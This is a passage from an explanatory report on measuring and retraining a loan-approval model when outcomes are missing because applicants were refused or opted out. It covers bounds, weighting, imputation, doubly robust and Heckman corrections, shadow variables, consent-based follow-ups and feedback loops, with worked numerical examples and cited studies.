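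Monedo's random approvals provide more reliable information than any of these guesses. Suppose the lender with 3,000 refusals had lent to 300 of the refused applicants, chosen at random, and 42 had repaid. It would estimate that the model had wrongly refused 14% of the 3,000, or 420 people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 300 to 540. The possible error rate across all 10,000 applicants would narrow from 4.8–44.8% to 7.8–20.2%. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from opt-outs, which accounted for a quarter of the original uncertainty. The experiment would be expensive because 258 of the 300 borrowers would default, which may be why such data come from a company that makes small loans.

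### Officers who disagree

Where human officers make the decisions, their disagreements can provide some of the same information at no extra cost. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) treats the assignment of officers as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a person gets a loan but has no connection with whether they would repay it. One officer might refuse an applicant whom a colleague would approve, and the lender has records of whether similar applicants approved by that colleague repaid their loans.

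Take applicants whose files look identical, and suppose each of three officers receives 1,000 of them at random.

| Officer | Approved | Defaulted | Possible default rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 900 | 81 | 8.1% to 18.1% |
| Baker | 600 | 45 | 4.5% to 44.5% |
| Costa | 850 | 102 | 10.2% to 25.2% |
| All three together | | | 10.2% to 18.1% |

Each range gives the worst-case bounds for one officer's applicants. Since the three groups are alike, the true rate must fall within all three ranges, as it did with the lender's branches. Ahmed's leniency sets the upper limit. Costa approved fewer people than Ahmed but had more defaults, and those defaults set the lower limit. If the model approves applicants with this file, its error rate for them is also between 10.2% and 18.1%, because each default is one error.

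To get an exact figure, Chen and colleagues need a much stronger assumption. Ahmed approved 300 more applicants than Baker and had 36 more defaults, a rate of 12%. This is the default rate for all applicants with that file, including the ones Ahmed refused, only if the extra people he approved are typical of them. They would be typical if both officers reacted to unrecorded warning signs in the same way and Ahmed were simply more generous to everybody. But Ahmed approved 50 more applicants than Costa and had 21 fewer defaults, which gives an impossible default rate of minus 42%, so the assumption must be false for at least one of the pairs. The bounds are still correct because they require only that the three groups are alike.

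Chen and colleagues also train models on the bounds. Their method chooses the prediction that would do the least damage in the worst case. If the default rate for a type of file could be from 40% to 70%, the method predicts default, because the rate could be up to 20 points above 50% but only 10 points below it.

The researchers tested this on 10,459 loans with known outcomes by inventing ten loan officers and hiding the outcomes of people those officers would have refused. Models trained on bounds did better than models trained only on approved loans, and their advantage grew as the officers relied more on unrecorded information. They also did better than the exact method, even in simulations where its assumption was true, probably because averages are easier to estimate than the ratio the exact method needs. Since the officers were invented, the experiment shows that the method works when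 its assumptions hold, but not that they hold in real lending offices. If difficult cases go to senior officers, the groups of applicants each officer sees aren't alike, and even the bounds can be wrong.

A lender may be able to show that it should replace a model without learning that model's error rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives conditions under which an analyst can construct a model that is more accurate for two groups than the existing one, and no less fair between them, whatever the missing outcomes are.

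### Officers who agree

Differences between officers don't help with applicants whom every officer refuses. If no officer ever lends to someone with a recent bankruptcy, the lender has no outcomes for such people, and a model trained on borrowers can only extrapolate to them. Reweighting can't fix this, since the data contains no such borrowers to give extra weight to.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using experts' agreement to fill in missing outcomes. They train a model to predict the human decision. If the model predicts that experts would almost never make the decision that reveals an outcome (they used a 5% cut-off), they record the outcome the experts evidently expected. The lender would label applicants with a recent bankruptcy as defaulters and use real outcomes for everybody else.

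The researchers tested the method on records from the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, the county that runs Hello Baby. They used the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the researchers could see whether a child later went into foster care only if workers had chosen to investigate the report. On the real data, the extra labels made no difference to overall performance because there were few calls that workers would almost certainly have dismissed. The method helped a lot on a partly artificial version of the data, designed so that workers confidently and correctly dismissed many calls. On that version, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly, and an ordinary test on investigated calls didn't reveal the problem.

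The method fails if experts agree for a bad reason. Loan officers might all believe that self-employed people don't repay, refuse nearly all of them, and so create labels that confirm the belief. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that the data alone can't show whether agreement reflects knowledge or a shared prejudice. Their later version at least checks whether an apparent consensus comes from many experts or from one or two who handled most of the cases. The New York study gives reason for caution, because judges there mostly agreed about which recorded traits made a defendant risky and still released many people who were predictably likely to miss court.

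In some settings even experts can't supply a trustworthy label. When a patient is in a coma after cardiac arrest, doctors decide whether to continue life support partly by predicting whether the patient will recover. If they stop treatment, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) warns that the usual assumptions for inferring the missing outcomes are hard to justify, because the decision may also depend on things doctors notice at the bedside and don't record.

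### Refused applicants and people who opt out

Refused applicants and applicants who opted out can look the same in a table of missing outcomes, but their outcomes are missing for different reasons. A lender refuses people largely because of what is in their files, which it usually keeps, while people who opt out do so for their own reasons and may leave no file. We can therefore learn little about opt-outs from research on judges' hidden information. A judge who sees a defendant for a few minutes may learn nothing useful from the defendant's appearance, whereas an applicant has had years to learn about their own finances and may know that their credit report contains somebody else's debts.

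The lender also has a good idea of how refused applicants differ from borrowers. If its model has any predictive value, they are worse risks on average. That gives parcelling a starting point, even if the exact factor is a guess. Opt-outs provide no such starting point. In the Philippine hiring experiment, people who asked for a human interviewer did slightly better on the later tests, and elsewhere the reverse may be true. A lender that followed the usual practice in reject inference and assumed that everyone missing was a bad risk could make its records less accurate than if it had done nothing.

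Opt-outs are in one respect an easier problem than refusals. When a model refuses everybody above a fixed threshold, the lender has no similar borrowers to learn from. Opting out, by contrast, rarely removes a whole type of person. In group B, 17.5% of applicants left, and most of them probably have close counterparts among the 82.5% who stayed. The lender still has to judge whether those who left differ from their counterparts in ways their files don't show. That is the harder problem for weighting, and it is why economists developed alternatives such as Heckman's selection model.

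| Method | Use for refused applicants | Use for opt-outs |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | Works if the lender counts its refusals | Works if the lender counts its opt-outs |
| Approving people at random | Works, at a price | The lender can't overrule an opt-out, but it can randomise who gets the offer |
| Contraction | Works if similar cases go to officers of differing leniency | Works in a modified form if similar people see different opt-out notices |
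| Reject inference | Modest gains at best | Needs the features of people who left, and a reason to think they are better or worse risks |
| Expert agreement | Works if the experts are right | Opting out is not an expert's prediction, so it can't serve as a label |

Opt-outs resemble the officers' experiment in that loan officers decide the cases of people who refuse the model, but these applicants chose the officer themselves. Both contraction and Chen and colleagues' method rule out this kind of assignment. In the earlier example, officers approved 600 of 1,000 such applicants. The model might have refused some of the 600, and their repayments would be rare evidence about its false positives, if the lender is allowed to score them afterwards. But if people whose files contain mistakes are the most likely to opt out, the model will look worse on the 600 than it would on a random group.

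A changed population and unseen outcomes can also hide each other. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that researchers usually treat them as separate problems, and warns that a seemingly harmless change in the population can conceal poor performance for people whose outcomes are systematically missing. For example, opt-outs might barely alter the average age and income of a lender's borrowers while the model wrongly refuses far more people in one small group. The problem grows if the lender keeps retraining the model on approved borrowers while its decisions change how applicants behave. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) examines this combination.

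Comparing branches is the closest equivalent to contraction. Suppose the branch that put its opt-out in small print attracts the same sort of applicants as the other branches. At that branch, 3% of applicants left and the measured error rate was 11.5%, while at the others 10% left and the error rate was 10%. Suppose again, for simplicity, that the lender knows everyone's outcome. The model's errors on those who stayed come to 11.2% of all applicants at the first branch (0.97 × 11.5%) and 9% at the others (0.9 × 10%). The extra 7% who leave when the notice is clear therefore account for about 2.2 points of error, so the model would misjudge about 31% of them. The lender can work this out without scoring anyone who refused, provided that everyone who leaves despite the small print would also leave if the notice were clear. The calculation doesn't cover the 3% who leave even with the small print.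 Like the defendants whom the most lenient judge detains, they are missing from every comparison, and they may be the people with the strongest reasons to distrust the model.

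## Correcting for the people who left

The lender measures a 10% error rate on the 9,000 applicants who did not opt out, but the rate for all 10,000 is 12%. As before, suppose the lender learns the outcome of everyone it scores, so that opt-outs are the only source of the gap. Statisticians have worked on gaps like this for decades, mostly in surveys and medical studies. Their simplest methods use the files the lender already has and assume that the information in them accounts for who opted out. Other methods replace that assumption with something else, such as an experiment or answers from people who opted out.

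### Weighting the people who stayed

Inverse-probability weighting makes each remaining person stand in for similar people who left. Write π(x) for the share of applicants with recorded features x who stay, and let G = 1 if the model misjudges a person. Each remaining record gets a weight of 1/π(x), and the estimated error rate for all N eligible people is

(1/N) × the sum of G/π(X) over everyone who stayed.

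In group A, 95% of applicants stayed, so each counts as 1.05 people. In group B, 82.5% stayed, so each counts as 1.21. These weights restore the original 60/40 mix of the two groups, which the opt-outs had shifted to about 63/37. But the estimated error rate is still 10%. The 570 errors in group A become 600 and the 330 in group B become 400, for a total of 1,000 errors among 10,000 people, while the true total is 1,200. All 200 missing errors are in group B, where the people who left were harder to predict than those who stayed.

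More information about each person might solve this. Suppose a short credit history explains the whole difference within group B, and the lender also knows who has one.

| Group B applicants | All | Opted out | Stayed | Errors among those who stayed | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 1,000 | 550 | 450 | 216 (48%) | 2.22 | 480 |
| Longer credit history | 3,000 | 150 | 2,850 | 114 (4%) | 1.05 | 120 |
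| Both | 4,000 | 700 | 3,300 | 330 (10%) | | 600 |

With weighting, the estimate now includes all 600 errors in group B and comes to 12% overall. Weighting works here because, within each row, the model would have been equally accurate for the people who left and the people who stayed. If people with short histories had left mainly because they knew of mistakes in their files, the estimate would still be too low, and nothing in the table would show it.

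The lender needs the third column of that table, the number of people of each type who left. Goel and colleagues proved that when recorded features affect who leaves, the lender cannot work out this number from the surviving data, however much it has. In that case, it has to rely on its own counts of any files it erases.

A lender that retrains its model has to apply the weights to both the training set and the test set. *ICYM2I* (2025) points out that a test set drawn from the remaining records is skewed in the same way as the training set, so correcting only the training set leaves the measured performance wrong.

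Very large weights are the main warning sign. The usual check is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With the weights in the table, and 1.05 for group A, the lender's 9,000 records carry about as much information as 8,550 equally weighted ones. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reports a much worse case from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 loan applications. It accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, and one accepted applicant had a weight of 307. The effective sample size of the 4,000 records was only 342. The case is only an analogy because the bank refused the missing people, and opt-outs will usually produce less extreme weights. If everyone of some type leaves, π(x) is zero for that type and no records remain to weight.

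However, moderate weights do not prove that the method has worked. The group weights were only 1.05 and 1.21, and they still gave the wrong answer.

### Filling in the missing results

The lender can also use imputation, which predicts the model's errors on the people who left. Let μ(x) be the model's error rate among people with features x who stayed. The estimate is the average of μ(X) over everyone eligible. In group B, the predicted errors are 48% of 1,000 people plus 4% of 3,000, or 600 again. With a few simple categories, imputation always gives the same answer as weighting. With dozens of features the two can differ, because weighting depends on modeling who leaves well, while imputation depends on accurately predicting the decision model's errors.

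The lender can estimate μ(x) in two ways, which have different legal consequences. The first is to predict each missing outcome and compare it with the decision model's output. For an applicant with a 30% chance of default, the model has a 30% chance of being wrong if it would approve them and a 70% chance if it would flag them. This method requires running the model on people who opted out of it. The second is to apply the error rates of similar people who stayed, which requires only the features or counts of those who left.

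Imputation also assumes that the information on file accounts for who left. Its failures are harder to spot than those of weighting, because the software will produce a confident prediction even for a type of applicant that hardly appears in the data. It helps to fit two quite different prediction models and check whether their predictions for the people who left differ. A single best guess for each person hides the uncertainty, so repeated random draws, like those of Dervovic and Cashmore, are safer.

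Applicants who withhold only a field or two are an easier case. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) discusses why some methods that statisticians consider biased, such as fitting a separate model for each pattern of gaps, can still predict as well as possible when fields are missing not at random. It distinguishes between predictions that use the fact that a field is blank and predictions that don't. If people who leave their income blank default more often, a model fitted to them will learn this. But the lender would then be scoring people partly on their decision to withhold something, which a right to withhold may not allow.

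### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimator starts with imputation and uses the weighted records to correct it. With R = 1 for people who stayed, it is

(1/N) × the sum over everyone eligible of [μ(X) + (R/π(X)) × (G − μ(X))].

Suppose the lender leaves credit history out of its imputation and predicts a 10% error rate for everyone in group B. That gives 400 errors, 200 too few. But the lender did use credit history in its weights. Among the 450 people with short histories who stayed, the model made 216 errors, 171 more than the predicted 45. Multiplying this difference by the weight of 2.22 adds 380 errors. Among the 2,850 with longer histories who stayed, the model made 171 fewer errors than predicted, and multiplying by the weight of 1.05 subtracts 180. The corrected total is 400 + 380 − 180 = 600, which is the true number of errors.

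The method also works when the imputed rates are right but the weights are wrong. If the imputed rates are 48% and 4% but everybody in group B gets the crude weight of 1.21, the predictions match the observed errors in both rows, so there is nothing to correct. The lender therefore needs only one of its two models to be right. If both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, as *Beyond the Training Distribution* shows, so it is usually small.

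The same paper tested a version of this estimator on intensive-care records from several American hospitals. The researchers trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different patients, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true error. Their estimator had the least bias at all three. On real outcomes, where the true error was unknown, plain weighting gave noticeably wider margins of error than their estimator did. In a further simulation, an unrecorded factor influenced both the outcome and whether it was observed, and every method they tried, including their own, became more biased as that factor grew stronger.

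An election survey shows how large that failure can be. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2025) examines a postal survey about the 2020 US presidential election. People who hadn't voted were less likely to reply, so turnout was 86.2% among those who replied, compared with an official figure of 66.4%. Weighting by age, sex, race, ethnicity and education lowered the estimate to 80.6%, which removed little more than a quarter of the error, and imputation lowered it to 82.9%. Ignoring a questionnaire is not the same as opting out of a model, but the lender has the same kind of problem in group B.

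### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed a way to deal with unrecorded reasons in 1979. His model has two equations. In the first, a person's inclination to stay is Zγ + u, where Z stands for recorded variables and u for everything else, and the person stays if the total is above zero. In the second, the quantity of interest is Xβ + v. If u and v are related, people who stay have unusual values of v, and their average is

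Xβ + c × λ, with λ = φ(z)/Φ(z).

Here z is the value of Zγ, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z, and c measures how strongly u and v move together. The more people leave, the larger λ becomes. When everybody stays, λ is zero and the distortion disappears.

The lender can try this on its branches. At the branch that put the opt-out in small print, 3% of applicants left and the measured error rate was 11.5%. Elsewhere 10% left and the rate was 10%. The corresponding values of λ are 0.070 and 0.195, so the error rate fell by 1.5 points while λ rose by 0.125. Extending that line back to λ = 0 gives an error rate of 12.3%, close to the true 12%. (This is an approximation, because an error either happens or doesn't. For yes-or-no results analysts normally use a version with two linked probability models.)

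The calculation uses the branch as an instrument, so the branch must affect who leaves but not how hard applicants are to predict. Levis and Kennedy (2025) note in *Discussion of "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"* that an instrument alone usually gives only a range, and that analysts need further assumptions to get a single figure. Heckman's model gets one by assuming the bell curve.

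Many analysts run the model without an instrument. The result then depends entirely on the curvature of λ, which is close to a straight line over much of its range, so the software can barely separate the correction from the ordinary features. The model has probably failed if the estimate jumps when the analyst adds or drops a variable, or if the estimated link between u and v reaches its maximum.

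A correction also relies more on the assumed bell curve when more people are missing. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey of academic researchers, randomised prizes, charity donations and reminders to create an instrument. About 1.9% of those who got neither incentives nor reminders completed the survey, compared with about 4.5% of those who got all of them. The correction therefore had to extrapolate from under 5% of people to everybody. A lender that still has data on 90% of its applicants would rely on the bell curve much less.

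### A later clue to the outcome

Another family of methods uses a shadow variable, which helps predict the outcome but has no effect of its own on who leaves, the opposite of an instrument. Formally, the shadow variable S must be related to Y and independent of R given Y and X. These methods allow for people leaving because of the outcome itself, which weighting can't handle.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and some opt out and have their outcomes withheld. The lender later learns which of the 1,000 missed a phone bill in the following year, including those who opted out. People who default are more likely to miss bills. Nobody knew about the missed bills when they chose whether to opt out, so it is at least plausible that the bills are related to that choice only through the money trouble that also leads to default.

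| | Defaulted and stayed | Repaid and stayed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a phone bill | 90 | 76 | 200 |
| Paid every phone bill | 60 | 684 | 800 |

Let a be the share of defaulters who stay and b the share of repayers who stay. If phone bills make no separate difference to staying, both rows must add up:

90/a + 76/b = 200 and 60/a + 684/b = 800.

The solution is a = 75% and b = 95%. The 150 defaulters who stayed therefore represent 150/0.75 = 200, and the true default rate is 20%, compared with 16.5% among those who stayed. Ordinary weighting by phone bills would give 17.3%, because it assumes that defaulters and repayers with the same bill record are equally likely to leave.

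With more variables, the analyst replaces a and b with a formula for the chance of staying. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Handling Nonignorable Missing Data* (Zhao, 2025) describes a version in which this chance depends on the outcome and some of the recorded features. The analyst chooses the formula's coefficients so that the weighted records match the known totals for everybody. The formula must leave out at least one useful recorded variable. If staying depends on the outcome and on every recorded variable, the data may not determine the answer, however many records there are.

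If missed bills were equally common among defaulters and repayers, the two equations would be equivalent and have no unique solution. If they were only slightly more common among defaulters, a few extra people in one cell could change the answer greatly. Bücker found this problem in his own 2013 study of the German bank, written with colleagues. They had used the number of months applicants had lived at their address as the shadow variable because it hardly affected acceptance, but it hardly predicted default either. Its strength was 0.33, and Bücker wanted at least 10. The study had estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for a good risk than for an otherwise identical bad one. On reanalysis, values from 1.6 to about 630,000 were compatible with the data.

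None of the bank's other 12 characteristics would have done better, and neither would any of six characteristics in a much larger set of 1.8 million applications to Lending Club, an American lender. Bücker explains that a lender building a scorecard to predict default will use any characteristic that helps, and that characteristic then affects acceptance directly. This argument applies to refused applicants. People who opt out make the choice themselves, without a scorecard, so a characteristic they couldn't have known at the time may still qualify. The lender can't prove that it does, because the condition involves outcomes the lender never sees.

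Text may be a newer source of clues about missing outcomes. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) had language models turn customer-service conversations into measurements related to the missing outcome. Their method makes weaker assumptions about these measurements than older methods do, and it produces a range rather than a single estimate. In experiments that combined real conversations with partly simulated data, the ranges were about 89% narrower than without the measurements. A lender that tried this with applicants' phone calls would have to ask whether an angry call is a sign of the outcome or the reason the person opted out. If it is the reason, the measurement isn't a shadow variable.

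When no suitable variable exists, the lender can assume a limit on how strongly the outcome affects leaving and check which conclusions still hold. Bücker did this with the bank's 5,908 existing customers, assuming that, among people with identical records, good risks were at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad ones. Nine features had looked like statistically significant predictors, but after allowing for this limit and for chance, he could be sure of the direction of only one feature's effect, that of the lowest class of credit bureau rating.

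### Asking people who opted out

It is often easier to collect the missing evidence, and for the lender, checking 100 opt-outs would improve the estimate more than any reweighting of its 9,000 records. Suppose it picks 100 of its 1,000 opt-outs at random, and all of them agree to let it check what the model would have decided. It finds that the model would have misjudged 30. The estimated error rate for everyone eligible is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%. The 30% has a margin of error of about nine points, but because opt-outs are only a tenth of applicants, this adds only about 0.9 points either way to the overall rate.

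Some people will refuse the follow-up. If 20 of the 100 refuse and the model would have misjudged 24 of the other 80, it would have misjudged between 24 and 44 of the whole sample, depending on the 20 who refused. These worst-case bounds put the overall estimate between 11.4% and 13.4%, before sampling error. That range is two points wide, compared with ten points without a follow-up.

Assuming that only one person in five would refuse may be optimistic. The election survey was a follow-up designed to learn about people who don't answer surveys, and only 48.3% of those it reached returned a questionnaire. If half of the lender's sample refused, the range would be five points wide. The lender should therefore spend its money on persuading a small sample to respond rather than on writing to all 1,000. A large, self-selected response would recreate the original problem, because the people who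 reply to a survey about a model they rejected may be the ones who mind it least.

The order in which people reply can also help. Suppose the lender does write to all 1,000 and sends one reminder.

| | Model would misjudge | Model would judge correctly | Share misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to the first letter | 60 | 280 | 18% |
| Agree to the reminder | 48 | 168 | 22% |
| Never agree (the lender cannot see this split) | 192 | 252 | 43% |

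Among the people the model would misjudge, 60 agree at first and 48 later, which fits a group of 300 in which a fifth of those remaining agree each time. Among the others, 280 agree at first and 168 later, which fits a group of 700 in which two-fifths of those remaining agree each time. The lender can therefore work out the last row from the first two. Assuming that people who never reply resemble those who reply late would give the wrong figures.

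Li and colleagues used a weaker form of this assumption, in which people's overall willingness to reply can change between the two requests as long as the outcome affects it equally both times. In their survey, turnout was 87.9% among people who replied to the first request, 81.9% among those who replied to the second, and 42.4% among those who never replied. Their main estimate of turnout was 66.5%, almost exactly the official figure, though the 95% interval ran from 54.8% to 78.1%, and another version of the method gave 61.1%. The assumption fails if some people always reply at once, or if something changes between the two letters, such as a news story appearing about the lender's model.

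*Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) compared a method based only on repeated requests with one that also used randomised payments, and checked both against the true averages. The researchers concluded that adding payments may work better in some cases, but that correcting with repeated requests alone is probably better than not correcting. They suggest that people with bad experiences may be especially reluctant to answer questions about them. A lender should expect the same reluctance from applicants whom models have wrongly rejected before.

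### Varying the notice at random

Once the law gives everyone an opt-out, the lender can no longer withhold it from a random half of applicants, but it can still randomise how it tells them about it. Suppose every applicant gets the same clear notice, and a random half also get a reminder before the model runs. In the group without the reminder, 10% opt out and the measured error rate among those who remain is 10%. In the group with the reminder, 14% opt out and the error rate is 9.3%. As shares of all applicants in each group, the errors are 9% and 8%. The reminder removed an extra 4% of applicants and one percentage point of errors, so the model would have misjudged 25% of those extra applicants.

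Like the comparison of branches, the experiment doesn't cover the 10% who leave anyway. Heckman's model can extend the result to them, and with these numbers it gives an overall error rate of 12.1%, but only if the bell-curve assumption is right. The experiment also needs a lot of applicants. With 5,000 in each half, the margin of error on the 25% would be about 27 points either way, and reducing it to five points would take about 300,000 applicants in total. The follow-up sample had a margin of nine points with 100 people interviewed.

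The lender can also randomise details such as whether the notice appears at the start of the form or just before submission, or which explanation comes first. The election researchers varied the survey's title, the position of the political questions, an advance postcard and whether the cash in the envelope was visible. Visible cash seemed to raise the response rate more among men than women. A change in a notice may also affect some groups of applicants more than others, so the lender should report which groups each version affected.

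The lender has an incentive to make its opt-out notice easy to miss, because keeping more people in the data narrows the worst-case bounds. A reminder makes more people leave, so it doesn't narrow them. But the people kept by a less visible notice are those who would have refused if they had understood their choice. The lender would be learning about them by scoring them against their wishes, and the usefulness of their records doesn't justify that. Limiting their chance to refuse for the sake of a better test would also undermine their legal right to do so.

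So the lender should only test versions of the notice that it would be willing to give everybody. It should decide in advance what counts as clear, ask a few applicants in each group whether they understood that they could refuse, and drop any version that falls below that standard. It is fair to analyse accidental differences between branches, but the branch with the small-print notice should get a proper one as soon as somebody spots the problem.

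### Using the data of people who refused

Several of these methods would be simple if the lender could run the model on all 1,000 stored applications, keep the results from the loan officers and delete them afterwards. This test wouldn't affect anyone's loan, but it may still breach a right like California's because it runs the model on people who refused it. Hiring an outside auditor to score the applications and return only a total doesn't avoid this problem.

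A refusal of data use can be even more restrictive. Mourby (2025), in *The 'DPIA+'*, repeats a point by Tazare and colleagues that England's health data opt-out blocks research even on the effects of the opt-out. Yet public bodies in the UK have a legal duty to look into possible discrimination. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court said the duty requires only reasonable steps. Mourby doesn't argue that the duty overrides anybody's opt-out, but she recommends that organisations assess before they start whether some groups may be missing, write down the risk, and warn the people who rely on the results. The duty doesn't bind private lenders, but the advice is sensible for them too.

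Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian went further and argued that ethics committees should normally allow low-risk research on health records without asking patients. They warned that requiring consent produces "distorted and sometimes completely fallacious results" and so leads to deaths. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (Ploug, 2020) replies that differences between people who refuse and people who agree may not bias a particular result, that a biased result may never affect anybody's treatment, and that statisticians can partly adjust for the bias. Ploug also thinks compulsion could damage the data. In studies he cites, 12% to 15% of patients already withheld information from their doctors because of privacy worries.

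The dispute is about medical research, and both sides' arguments are weaker when applied to the lender. Ploug seems too confident in statistical adjustment, given that weighting left most of the error in the election survey. A loan model also affects the people it still scores straight away, so a hidden flaw is an immediate concern. But the lender can usually measure how much it stands to learn. If the worst-case bounds already show that opt-outs are too few to change its decision, it has no reason to use the data of people who refused. If the bounds are too wide, a random sample of willing people will often be enough. The case for scoring people without their permission is weak when asking 100 of them would answer most of the question.

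Aggregate counts of opt-outs by group, age band and credit history band are the least intrusive option. They make weighting possible and let a regulator see who is leaving. But a count of one or two people in a small town may identify them, so the bands have to be broad. Somebody who refused all use of their data could also reasonably object that counting them is a use. And the counts don't show the mistakes in people's files that may have led them to leave.

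A lender can measure its model's accuracy on people who opted out by asking for their separate consent to run it once, only as a test, with no effect on the loan. Someone who doesn't want a machine to decide their case may not mind this. Ploug favours tiered consent for research, which lets people agree to broad categories of use or insist on being asked about each project, and the same idea fits here. The lender should ask only after the loan officer has decided, because an applicant who is waiting for money may not feel free to refuse. It is unclear whether California's 12-month wait before asking for consent again would apply to a request for a test-only score.

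People who agree to a new consent request are also self-selected, so the lender should ask a random sample, record how many refuse, and put bounds on the refusers' results instead of treating those who agree as typical.

### Which method fits which records

| What the lender has | What it can use | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of opt-outs | Worst-case bounds | Nothing about who left |
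| Counts of opt-outs by type | Weighting or imputation by type | Within each type, the model would do equally well on those who left and those who stayed |
| Full files on everyone, and permission to use them | Doubly robust estimation | The files explain who left, and at least one of the two models is right |
| Full files and randomly varied notices | A comparison of the versions, or Heckman's model | The notice affects only who leaves; Heckman's model also needs the bell curve |
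| A later record on everyone that helps predict the outcome | Shadow-variable methods | The record has no link with leaving beyond the outcome and the recorded features |
| Consent from a random sample of opt-outs | A direct estimate, with bounds for those who refuse | Only that the sample was random |
| Replies to two or more requests | The repeated-contact method | The outcome affects willingness to reply equally each time |
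| Files with single fields withheld, and known outcomes | A separate prediction model for each pattern of gaps | People will go on withholding fields for similar reasons |
| Nobody left of a certain type | Bounds for that type | Any narrower figure is a guess based on other types |

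## Retraining on the people who remain

Opt-outs can also change the model. Suppose the 1,000 applicants who refused the model's decision also refused the use of their data, so the lender has to retrain on the 9,000 who stayed. The new model may be as good as one fitted to all 10,000, or it may be noisier, or wrong about certain kinds of people, depending mostly on why the 1,000 left.

### When losing people changes the model

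A model learns from past records how often people with given features default. Among people with the same features,

odds of default among those who stay = true odds × (share of defaulters who stay ÷ share of repayers who stay),

where the odds are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. Take 1,000 self-employed applicants with almost identical files, 300 of whom would default, and suppose that 500 of the 1,000 leave.

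| Who leaves | Defaulters who stay | Repayers who stay | Default rate the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 defaulters and 350 repayers | 150 | 350 | 30% |
| 100 defaulters and 400 repayers | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| 200 defaulters and 300 repayers | 100 | 400 | 20% |

When defaulters and repayers are equally likely to leave, the model still learns the right rate, 30%, but with a margin of error of about 4 points instead of 2.8. If only 20 self-employed people stayed, the margin would be about 20 points, and the model could easily treat the next self-employed applicant as far safer or riskier than they are.

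When opting out depends on the outcome, the model learns the wrong rate. Self-employed people with steady incomes might opt out because they expect the model to misread their accounts, which would raise the learned default rate to 40%. A lender that refuses anyone above 35% would then start refusing all self-employed applicants of this kind.

Even if leaving depends only on recorded features, opt-outs can shift the predictions of a retrained model that isn't flexible enough to fit each kind of applicant separately. For example, a simple model might fit one straight line relating income to default for all applicants. If one kind of applicant becomes rarer in the data, the line moves towards the others, even though nothing about the rarer kind has changed.

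Goetze, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *FLOSS*, studied opt-outs from training directly, but only in simulations. They looked at federated learning, in which each person's device trains a shared model on its own data and sends back only the resulting adjustments. People can use the model without contributing to its training. Goetze and colleagues argue that the withheld data are probably missing not at random, because people may opt out when their data are sensitive or when the model works poorly for them. In the simulations, adding users didn't make an uncorrected model more accurate.

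One correction uses users' satisfaction ratings to estimate how likely each person was to contribute data, then gives more weight to contributors who resemble those who refused. As the number of users grew, its accuracy approached that of a model with no missing data. The method needs a shadow variable, such as the device's processing power, and assumes that people's data affect their refusal only through their satisfaction. A lender would find it hard to use, because applicants who opt out before being scored have no experience of the model to rate.

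### How errors and departures feed each other

If a model serves a group badly, more of its members may leave, and the next version then has less data about them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, described this loop with one equation for each group:

users next round = users this round × ν(loss) + newcomers.

The loss measures how badly the model serves the group, and ν is the share of users who stay at that level of loss.

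A simple example shows how retraining on the users who remain can make a small imbalance grow. Suppose half of users want the answer −1, half want +1, and the model must give everyone the same answer. Each user's loss is the squared distance from the answer they wanted, so an answer of 0 gives both groups a loss of 1. Suppose also that a share e^(−loss) of each group stays each round, and that equal numbers of newcomers join each group. If the +1 group reaches 51% of the data by chance, the best answer moves to 0.02. The +1 group's loss falls to 0.96 and the −1 group's rises to 1.04, so a larger share of the −1 group leaves. In the next round the +1 group has 51.1% of the data, and its lead keeps growing.

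Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated two equally large groups that a single classifier could serve well. In each round, each group lost a share of its users equal to its error rate. The model was fair at first, but in most runs one group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds.

To get evidence from people, the researchers recruited 1,000 online workers to retype tweets using an autocomplete system. Some workers got tweets in African-American English and others in standard American English, and the systems had learned from different mixtures of the two. The workers rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate many rounds, so nobody actually left. The workers also typed in the dialect they were assigned, which may not have been their own. The experiment supports the idea that worse service makes people less willing to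 stay, but it is only an analogy for opting out of a loan decision.

As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues tested distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model to do well under the worst plausible mixture of users. It ignores cases with small losses and gives extra weight to those with large ones, so the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. In the autocomplete study, it raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%, while the majority did slightly worse. But Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. It can also give extra weight to corrupted records as if they came from a badly served minority.

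### Three rounds at the lender

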